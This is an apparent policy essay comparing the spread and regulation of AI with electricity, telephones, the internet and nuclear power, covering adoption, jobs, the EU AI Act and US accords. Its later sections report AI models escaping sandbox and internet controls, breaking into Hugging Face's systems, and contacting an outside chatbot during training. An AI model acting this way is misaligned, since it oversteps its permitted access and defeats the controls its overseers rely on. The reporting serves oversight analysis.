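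Claude is especially popular with programmers, so it is not a typical chatbot. Coding made up more than half of its use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. Still, a gap in how intensively people use AI is to be expected, because heavy use is expensive. The American firms that use AI most spend around $7,200 per employee per month, more than twice India's annual income per person.

Language is another obstacle for AI. A phone line carries Igbo as well as English, but a model has to learn each language from text. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, people in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have few digital resources, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. Better models have helped in bigger languages. The share of people using AI in South Korea rose by 43% between June 2025 and early 2026, which Microsoft attributes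 partly to a model that was much better at Korean.

Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the least-served languages gained about four. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. These counts show where developers have put effort, not how well a big commercial chatbot handles Igbo. Still, developers who want to make an Igbo farming assistant have little to start from.

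The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries adapt cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs. A small open-weight model that runs on an ordinary phone would be AI's closest equivalent to a second-hand handset, but it would not do the work of a team of agents. AI's simplest uses are therefore spreading somewhat like mobile networks, while its most valuable uses look more like the fixed telephone, which poor countries had but hardly used.

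### Farms without power

Electricity was also slow to reach some parts of rich countries. In 1930 about 85% of American homes off the farm had electricity, but only 10% of farms did, according to the Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States*. Appel and colleagues put the delay between cities and farms at more than 30 years. If a mile of line costs a power company $2,000, that is $50 per house for 40 houses in a town, or $667 per farm for three farms. Most companies preferred the town until the government began lending money for rural lines in the 1930s.

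Farmers got telephones much earlier than electricity. In 1920 about 39% of farms had a telephone, slightly more than the share of all American homes. A telephone line carries very little current, so groups of neighbours could put up their own cheaply, sometimes along their fences, without the large company that electricity needed.

Within the United States, AI has no comparable last mile to build, and differences in use between places seem to follow people's jobs. Washington, D.C. uses Claude 3.8 times as much as expected for its population, including a lot of document editing, and Utah's use relative to its population is almost as high.

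### Factory hands, operators and graduates

Electricity moved people off farms and into factories. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, 2021) compared American counties between 1910 and 1940. Power companies tended to build lines where business was already growing, so the researchers used each area's potential for hydroelectric power, which depends on its rivers and hills, to separate the effect of the lines from that earlier growth. They found that the average expansion of high-voltage lines raised the share of workers who operated machines by 3.3 percentage points and lowered the share who farmed by 2.1 points.

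Electrification did not benefit every factory worker. In *Taking Technology to Task*, Rowena Gray (2013) found that it raised demand for clerical, planning and people skills and lowered demand for jobs that relied on dexterity, many of them in the middle of the pay scale. The office computers of the 1980s had a similar effect.

Mechanical telephone dialling is a clear case of one technology eliminating one job. In the early twentieth century, operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical dialling in more than half of its network, one exchange at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses census records to compare cities before and after they switched. The number of young women working as operators in a city fell by 50% to 80% soon after the change.

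Later groups of young women were no less likely to have a job, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But ten years after telephone operators lost their jobs, they were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have a lower-paid job or none. The change also came slowly enough for the labour market to adjust in most places. Almon Strowger patented an automatic switch in 1891, but AT&T didn't begin installing dial exchanges until 1919 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978.

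Broadband helped some workers and hurt others. The Norwegian government began paying to extend broadband around 2000, but its budget was limited, so some municipalities got it years before others. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) used this staggered timing to compare them. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of households that could get broadband raised skilled workers' wages by about 0.2%, while the least-educated workers did worse. Broadband helps people analyse information and make decisions, but it replaces some of the work of filing and copying.

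These studies all find gains on average but losses for a particular group. The losers were dexterous factory workers in one case, women already working as switchboard operators in another, and workers with little schooling in a third. No single group typically lost out from energy technologies or from communication technologies.

### One wire or one network

Power and communication companies both tended towards monopoly, for different reasons. Suppose the power lines on a street cost $10,000 a year and serve 100 homes. One company has to recover $100 from each home, but if two companies each ran their own lines and served half the homes, they would have to recover $200 from each. So most towns ended up with one power supplier. But this advantage was local, so a Chicago utility gained nothing over a Boston one by having more customers.

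A communication network's advantage grows with every customer it adds, wherever they live. After Bell's main telephone patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent companies entered the market, and by 1907 they had about half of America's telephones. AT&T refused to connect many of them to its long-distance lines and bought others, and it later served about four in five of the country's phones. Internet search became even more concentrated, and Google handles roughly nine in ten searches worldwide.

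Companies that sell AI models own no physical connection to their customers, and each customer gains little when others join, so these companies have neither the full advantage of a power utility nor that of a telephone network. The market is still concentrated because frontier models cost so much to train that few companies try, and few businesses have turned to open models. The heaviest users supply most of the leading companies' revenue from businesses, so a fairly small number of buyers can shift market share quickly.

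The supply chain is more concentrated further up. Nvidia supplies much of the world's AI computing power. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips and most of its rivals', using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The closest precedent is the electrical equipment industry. General Electric and Westinghouse pooled their patents in 1896 and together supplied much of the generating equipment in the United States.

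Chip suppliers have therefore had more control over prices than model makers. In most quarters of 2024 and 2025, Nvidia kept more than 70 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs, while the price of a token fell steeply. With earlier energy and communication technologies, by contrast, the company that dealt directly with the public usually had the monopoly. The balance could change if chips from Google and others take more of the market, or if AI companies start tying customers to themselves through stored data and custom agents.

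### Jobs in the AI era

The strongest evidence that AI has had little effect on jobs comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed to chatbots, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of hours and earnings, then compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. The average effect on hours and earnings was close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

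Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, and their pay rose very little as a result. But the records end in 2024, before most firms had AI agents. The survey also covered people already working in these occupations, so it provides little evidence about people who failed to get a first job.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) uses monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. From late 2022 to 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to the least exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and employment changed more than pay.

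AI may not have caused the whole decline, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to remove such influences by comparing workers within the same firm in the same month and by excluding technology companies and computer jobs, and the decline remained. But a firm short of money may cut trainee accountants before trainee warehouse staff for reasons unrelated to AI, and the difference would still look like an effect of exposure to AI.

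If the finding is right, AI has so far had the opposite effect to the dial telephone, which hurt the women who already had jobs but not those who came after them. AI seems to spare experienced staff and make it harder for newcomers to get hired. A likely reason is that models learned from written material, which conveys the textbook knowledge of a new graduate better than the judgement of someone with ten years in the firm.

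Newer figures show no wider loss of jobs. Esposito and Zhang studied job creation and cuts at American workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026, and found that industries more exposed to language models did no worse than others. Both work for micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI models, but their finding agrees with the Danish one. Microsoft reports that the number of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025 to a record 2.2 million, and that it was still about 4% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier.

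This is consistent with the fall in employment among young workers, because they are a small part of the workforce. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an industry's staff and half of them are in highly exposed jobs. A 16% fall among that half would reduce the industry's employment by only about 0.6%, which ordinary ups and downs would hide.

New firms could also make up for lost jobs, but official statistics would record them late. Esposito and Zhang calculate that, in the computing era, firms that hired their first employee in 1978 or later provided 42% of payroll jobs by 1998. Recent studies they cite find 10% to 20% more new businesses in the industries where AI helps founders most. But these studies mainly count registrations and applications, and many new businesses never hire anyone.

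How much workers suffer during the transition to AI may depend on how fast it spreads. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden improvement in AI immediately cuts the hours that employers pay for by 4.6%. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years, because new products have time to find customers. The model also predicts no visible effect on payrolls yet, which is also what we would see if AI had no effect on jobs.

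## How energy and communication technologies came to be regulated

The European Union (EU) began enforcing its rules on general-purpose AI models in August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. In the United States, Congress took 32 years to regulate telephone companies and 53 to regulate interstate sales of electricity. Going by these dates, governments acted far sooner on AI than on either older technology, but this compares European law with American law and leaves out the insurers and state officials who made rules for electricity within five years.

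### Fires, rates and holding companies

Fire insurers wrote the first American rules on electricity. *NEC History*, a short account of the country's electrical code, reports that one insurer had counted 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills by 1881. In 1882, the year the Pearl Street station opened, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' association, adopted the wiring rules of its New York counterpart, according to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC History and Purpose*. Other groups wrote their own rules, and by the end of 1895 the country had five competing standards, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *Growth, challenges, and milestones*. Insurers, engineers and architects met in New York in 1896 to agree on a single set, and the National Electrical Code came out the next year.

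The code had no legal force at first. According to the preface to the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code*, delegates had only voted to recommend it to their own associations. But an insurer could refuse to cover a badly wired building, and cities and states later wrote the code into law. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) took over publishing it in 1911, and all 50 states have adopted it.

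State officials regulated prices. According to the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Department of Public Utilities history*, the state set up a board to supervise gas companies in 1885, 56 years after Boston's gas company began selling gas in 1829. The state added electric companies on 8 June 1887, less than five years after Pearl Street opened, because the board already supervised a similar business. A mayor or any twenty customers could ask the board to investigate a company's rates, and it could order a reduction. The same law made it harder for a new company to enter a town that already had one.

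State regulation of utilities is usually dated to 1907, when New York and Wisconsin set up stronger commissions. Most other states copied them within about 15 years. Samuel Insull had called for such commissions as early as 1898. Utilities had reason to support them because a company with a protected territory could borrow more cheaply, and the likely alternative was city ownership, which Massachusetts had allowed since 1891.

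State commissions had no power over electricity that crossed a state border. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that Rhode Island could not raise the price at which one of its utilities sold power to a company in Attleboro, Massachusetts. No federal agency could set that price either. Meanwhile, holding companies had bought up utilities in many states, and by 1932 eight of them controlled nearly three-quarters of the private industry. Insull's group collapsed that year and ruined many small investors. Congress responded with the Public Utility Act of August 1935. The Act forced the large holding companies to simplify or break up, and it put interstate wholesale prices under the Federal Power Commission. Since 1920 the Commission had mainly licensed hydroelectric dams.

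Federal loans for rural lines, which began the same year, went mainly to cooperatives because price rules would not make private companies want to serve farms.

### Telephone companies as railroads

The first commercial telephone exchange opened in New Haven, Connecticut, in January 1878. On 18 June 1910, Congress put interstate telephone, telegraph and cable companies under federal control through the Mann-Elkins Act. It gave the job to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had supervised railroads since 1887. Under a clause reprinted in Chest of Books' *The Interstate Commerce Act*, the companies were to be "considered and held to be common carriers", meaning businesses that must serve every customer on reasonable terms. The Commission could now decide whether a telephone rate was unjust, according to Cybertelecom (2016), a blog on communications law.

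The 1910 act also took power away from the states. In *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Boegli* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the act had placed telegraph companies under a uniform national rule. But the Commission was busy with railroads and made little use of its new powers, so effective federal supervision came later than the law, which had itself taken 32 years.

The government then turned to ownership. By 1913 the Justice Department was threatening to break up AT&T over its treatment of independent telephone companies. That December Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, wrote to the attorney general promising that AT&T would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independents to its long-distance lines and stop buying competitors. This letter, the Kingsbury Commitment, was not a law, but AT&T knew it would face a lawsuit if it broke its promises. The promise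 not to buy competitors lasted until 1921, when Congress allowed such purchases again with the Commission's approval.

The Communications Act of 1934 moved federal powers over telephone companies to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission, which also licensed radio stations. Massachusetts had begun general supervision of telephone companies in 1914, 27 years after it began supervising electric companies, and from 1919 a single state department handled both. American telephone and electricity companies therefore came under much the same regulation, with controls on prices, service and ownership.

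### The internet's early rules

Governments regulated the internet to some extent even during the two decades when they are believed to have left it alone. The US government shut down its own internet backbone in April 1995, leaving commercial networks to carry the traffic. In February 1996, Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send indecent material to children online. The Supreme Court struck down most of those provisions in 1997 because they also restricted adults' speech.

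One part that survived, Section 230, became the first lasting American rule for the internet. It generally protects companies that run websites from liability for what their users post. Congress was reacting to a 1995 case in which a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a company that removed some harmful posts would have been in more legal danger than one that removed none.

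Restrictions came much later, mostly from Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies can do with personal data, took effect in May 2018, 23 years after the internet's commercial opening. It did, however, replace a weaker European data law from 1995. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to act on illegal content and the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks they create for society.

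### Nuclear power

Congress regulated nuclear power before anyone could buy it. The atomic bomb prompted the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which made the federal government the only legal owner of the materials that fuel bombs and reactors. A new act in 1954 let private companies apply for licences to build and run reactors. The country's first full-scale civilian nuclear plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in December 1957.

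The government could control nuclear power because it started with nearly all the fuel and most of the knowledge. But it also had to help the industry. Insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress capped what operators could owe, a protection somewhat like Section 230. Until 1975 a single agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

### Fixed plants and travelling messages

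A power station can't move, and a meter records how much electricity each customer uses, so a town or state board can inspect the plant, check the accounts and set a price on its own. It can't do this alone when the power crosses a border, which was the issue in the Attleboro case.

Messages crossed borders from the start. Twenty European governments signed a convention on international telegraph traffic in 1865, when the telegraph was about two decades old. A regulator that can't inspect every message has to regulate the companies that carry messages, the platforms that publish them or the kinds of content people may send.

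The telephone shows that regulation doesn't depend only on whether a technology carries energy or messages. Telephone wires created local monopolies, as electric wires did, so regulators treated the two industries alike on price. They treated telephone companies like the post on content, and nobody held AT&T responsible for what callers said. The internet ran over wires that regulators already oversaw, and most of the new rules concerned what people did with it.

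### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed an AI law in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems by use into unacceptable-risk, high-risk and limited-risk groups. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so member states and the European Parliament added a chapter on such models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The law took effect in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages set out in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

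| Date | What begins | Years after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on uses such as social scoring | 2.2 |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2.7 |
| August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and disclosure rules for chatbots | 3.7 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 5.0 |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 5.7 |

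The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time.

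The EU AI Act's high-risk rules borrow from the regulation of physical products, including electrical ones. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with them, much as a builder can rely on the wiring code. National authorities enforce these rules under the same regulation they use for other products, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*.

The chatbot rules in the EU's AI Act are a form of communication regulation. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to AI, and companies have had to label deepfakes, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). From December, the Act also bans AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

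The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models is closest to the Digital Services Act. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks to society, and the Commission enforces these rules itself instead of leaving them to national authorities. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The rules also cover companies based outside Europe that offer their models there.

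The EU AI Act resembles energy regulation in one respect: it uses a measurable quantity, like a power station's capacity, to identify risk. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But unlike a reactor operator, a developer doesn't need a licence before release. Providers notify the Commission and can then release the model.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office prefers to hold informal talks with providers before using its strongest powers, and it expects to continue or intensify those talks. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

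European regulators applied older laws to AI before they applied the AI Act. Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to block ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, four months after its release. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission opened a case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026 over sexual images made with its Grok tool. Rules came quickly, as they did for electric companies in Massachusetts, because regulators for something similar already existed.

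### American states and the White House accord

The United States has no comparable national law, so the states have acted first, as they did on electricity. In May 2024 Utah began requiring some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI, and Colorado passed a broader law against discrimination by AI systems, which it postponed before it took effect. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

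The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). When Congress displaced state power over interstate messages in 1910, it gave that power to an existing commission that could order a company to change its rates. Under the AI proposal, no equivalent body would take over from the states. Congress had not enacted the proposal by the summer of 2026, and *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House bill, was still a discussion draft in June.

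Federal policy towards model developers has instead relied on agreement. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release for a voluntary review, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September, campaigners were still asking the president to publish the framework behind the review (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

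On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, developers of frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee that oversees all of this, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from breaking into other systems. The provision on break-ins followed reports by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments.

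The accord had no deadlines until the White House and the companies agreed on some in December. By 31 December 2026, each company should have its safety team and auditor in place and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a board review. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the pledges remain voluntary and nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

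Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Kingsbury Commitment was also a promise with no statute behind it, but AT&T made it to avoid a lawsuit the government was ready to bring. The accord contains only a remark that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. The auditors resemble the inspectors who checked wiring for fire insurers, but the insurers lost money when a building burned down, while an AI company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. If insurers began to require these audits before covering AI companies, or a state wrote them into law, the accord could become binding as the wiring code did.

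The US government has been much stricter about chips. In October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release, it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Like the early controls on nuclear material, this rule targets a physical input that few suppliers can make. It limits who abroad can build powerful models but does not restrict what American companies do with theirs.

### AI companies as utilities or carriers

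The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed applying the older law of networks, platforms and utilities directly to AI, including rules that stop a supplier from favouring its own products or refusing to serve a rival. Sam Altman was describing how OpenAI would charge when he compared AI to a metered utility, but the comparison raises the question of whether the rest of utility law should apply too.

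Price controls would be hard to justify while customers can switch AI suppliers easily and prices are falling. A utility also gets a protected territory in return for its capped price, and giving today's leading AI companies protected territories would create the monopoly that the price cap is supposed to control.

A duty to serve every customer is more plausible, especially for companies that supply chips and cloud computing to their own competitors. When computing power is short, a supplier that also sells AI products has an obvious reason to supply itself first. For the models themselves, though, the duty conflicts with safety. A telephone company can carry every call because it takes no part in the conversation, but a chatbot writes its side, and governments want its maker to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon. Applying the duty to models would require an exception for dangerous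 requests, and someone would have to decide which requests qualify.

For the same reason, AI companies probably can't rely on Section 230, which covers content that someone else provides, though courts have not settled the question.

### Whether AI came under rules sooner

The table below shows the time from the first commercial service to the first binding rule that covered a whole country or the whole EU and targeted the technology itself. A negative number means the rule came first.

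| Technology and place | Service began | First binding rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | December 1957 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | −11.4 |
| AI, China | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | Measures on generative AI, August 2023 | 0.7 |
| Internet, United States | April 1995 | Communications Decency Act, February 1996 | 0.8 |
| Electricity, Britain | Autumn 1881 | Electric Lighting Act, August 1882 | about 1 |
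| AI, European Union | November 2022 | AI Act's bans, February 2025 | 2.2 |
| Telephone, United States | January 1878 | Mann-Elkins Act, June 1910 | 32.4 |
| Electricity, United States | September 1882 | Public Utility Act, August 1935 | 53.0 |
| AI, United States | November 2022 | None by December 2026 | over 4 |

The EU's AI Act may be the first comprehensive legal framework for AI anywhere, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, but China had binding rules for generative AI 18 months before the EU's first bans applied. Chinese companies opened their chatbots to the general public only after regulators had cleared them. That clearance is closer to a reactor licence than anything in the European or American rules.

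AI came under binding rules sooner than telephones and electricity did in the United States, by decades in the EU's case. That remains true if the count starts with GPT-2 in February 2019, which lengthens the EU's time to six years. AI was not regulated sooner than nuclear power, and it was regulated sooner than the internet only in China, by a few weeks. The United States has already gone five times as long without a national AI law as it did without a national internet law.

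Parliament regulated electricity within about a year of Britain's first public supply, in the town of Godalming. Under the Electric Lighting Act, companies needed official permission to lay cables in the streets, and the local council could buy them out after 21 years. Among the cases here, this is the clearest exception to the idea that energy technologies go unregulated for decades. Britain also regulated the telephone quickly. London's first exchange opened in 1879, and in December 1880 a court ruled that a telephone was legally a telegraph, which put it under the Post Office's existing monopoly.

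The gap between Britain and the United States has more to do with government than with technology. Parliament could legislate for the whole country, while Congress left local services to the states until companies outgrew them. Britain's early regulation also made investors reluctant to pay for power stations, because a council could take them over after 21 years. In 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years.

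## How much time each pattern leaves for oversight

Parliament wrote its first electricity law before anyone knew how the industry would develop, and had to loosen it six years later. David Collingridge, who taught technology policy at Aston University, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee which of its effects will need changing. By the time the harms are obvious, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

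Collingridge wanted governments to favour technologies whose mistakes are quick to notice and cheap to correct, rather than rely on better forecasting. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, because models improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof.

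The time available for oversight starts when a technology's harms become visible and ends when the technology is too widespread or too widely copied to change easily.

### From a tenth of users to half

A rough measure of this oversight window is the time adoption takes to go from 10% to 50% of its ceiling. At 10%, enough people use a technology for some of its harms to appear. At 50%, a drastic change to it would disrupt much of the economy. By the logistic formula,

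10-to-50 time = 2.20 / r

which is half the 10-to-90 time.

The EU's recent laws suggest how much legislators can do in that time. The Digital Services Act took 3.2 years from proposal to full application. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took 5.3 years from proposal to enforcement, and its high-risk rules will have taken 6.6 years if the EU keeps to its current date. The table assumes that legislators propose a law when adoption reaches 10%, and that everyone eventually adopts the technology.

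| Pace of adoption | Growth rate r | Years from 10% to 50% | Adoption after 3.2 years | Adoption after 5.3 years | Adoption after 6.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | 0.14 | 16 | 15% | 19% | 22% |
| The internet at work | 0.33 | 7 | 24% | 39% | 50% |
| US firms' use of AI | 0.47 | 5 | 33% | 57% | 71% |

At the electric motor's pace, even the slowest of these laws would apply before a quarter of factories had switched. At the pace of American firms' AI use, a law that took as long as the AI Act's model rules would apply after most firms had adopted AI. American firms passed 10% adoption some time ago, so the United States has less time than the table suggests. If Congress took up a law in January 2027 and needed 5.3 years, enforcement would begin in spring 2032. On the current trend, half of American firms would be using AI about three years before that.

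Legislators can act before 10%. The European Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, but member states and the European Parliament later had to add the rules on general-purpose models, an example of Collingridge's dilemma.

Reaching 50% also matters less if one company can still change the product for everyone. An electrician had to visit each badly wired house to make it safe. An AI company that runs its models in its own data centres can correct a fault for hundreds of millions of people in a day. Some customers will complain because they have built their work around the old behaviour, but the company can still make the change. AI could therefore remain easy to correct much later in its spread than electricity did, as long as people use it through the developer's servers.

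### How quickly others catch up

That advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Everyone who downloads them keeps a working copy that the developer can't recall.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual models can be further behind. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April, which put it between five and eight months behind. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier.

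The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, finds that open models are roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, probably because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The article adds that users can remove an open model's guardrails.

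On any of these estimates, others catch up with the best models in well under a year, while adoption takes about five years to go from 10% to 50% even on the fastest path. Access to models can also spread without wide adoption. Although few American businesses use open models, a criminal group needs only one copy.

The lag is short partly because a given ability keeps getting cheaper to produce. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) argues that when algorithms and chips improve, more people can afford to train a model of a given ability, and those with the most compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models) can train a stronger one. New abilities therefore tend to appear first among the biggest spenders and then spread to everyone else.

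Suppose training a model costs $100 million today and better algorithms cut the compute it needs threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate. Training a model with the same ability would cost $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and under $4 million after three. A modest start-up could then afford what only a handful of companies can afford today.

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed in 2025 that governments use this interval, which she called an adaptation buffer, to prepare. She argued that trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading at all would take very intrusive controls and would probably fail. But when a leading company first builds a model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, governments know roughly what many more people will soon be able to use. They could spend the intervening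 months getting companies that sell custom DNA to screen their orders.

An adaptation buffer is useful only if people outside the company know it has started. If a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and open models match it four months after the release, the buffer lasts seven months but the public can use only four. Companies can lengthen the useful part by giving defenders access before everyone else. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

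A six-month buffer does not protect people from attacks that take days to prepare. Programmers often publish a security fix in a browser's public code before users receive the update, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with the best hacking scores, had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In that case, the time that matters is the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it, which browser makers can shorten themselves.

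### Use before release

A laboratory can use a model for months before the public hears of it. During that time, adoption surveys don't include the model and outsiders have nothing to copy, but the model can still do damage.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats research, use by staff and public release as separate stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI gives three reasons for tight controls on research. Models at that stage have not had all their safety training or reviews. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI combined 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow. During training, models also take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually.

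An incident in July 2026 helps show why OpenAI is worried. During a cybersecurity test, its models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident only after an internal service that the models had been misusing became unstable and stopped.

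On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. This time the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began looking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours later. It then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent blocks.

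OpenAI says it can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time people take to give the order, which was most of the delay in September. The system now stops a job automatically, though, if it detects internet access. Delays of hours matter because so many agents can run at once. If 10,000 agents ran unsupervised for two and a half hours, they would work 25,000 hours in total, more than twelve years of full-time work for one person.

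Legislators can't respond at that speed, so any rules for this stage have to be in place beforehand. Most existing rules are OpenAI's own. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger, regardless of release plans. In August, OpenAI reported early evidence that its Astra model might reach that level for hacking, and announced that it had paused some training for two weeks (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). It later delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

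These decisions suggest that a company can slow down when its own tests raise concerns. But outsiders have little way to judge whether it slowed down enough. In *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a critic reports looking for a published standard for when paused work may resume and finding mostly phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level". In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a major training run. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in the aviation and nuclear industries, as a goal to work towards.

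Developers have fewer legal duties before they release a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws such as the AI Act, covers internal models only in some cases. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, would require American developers to report risks from internal use. Reporting would help because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a laboratory can tell how far AI has automated its research much more reliably than outsiders can infer it from indirect signs.

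### Power stations and published text

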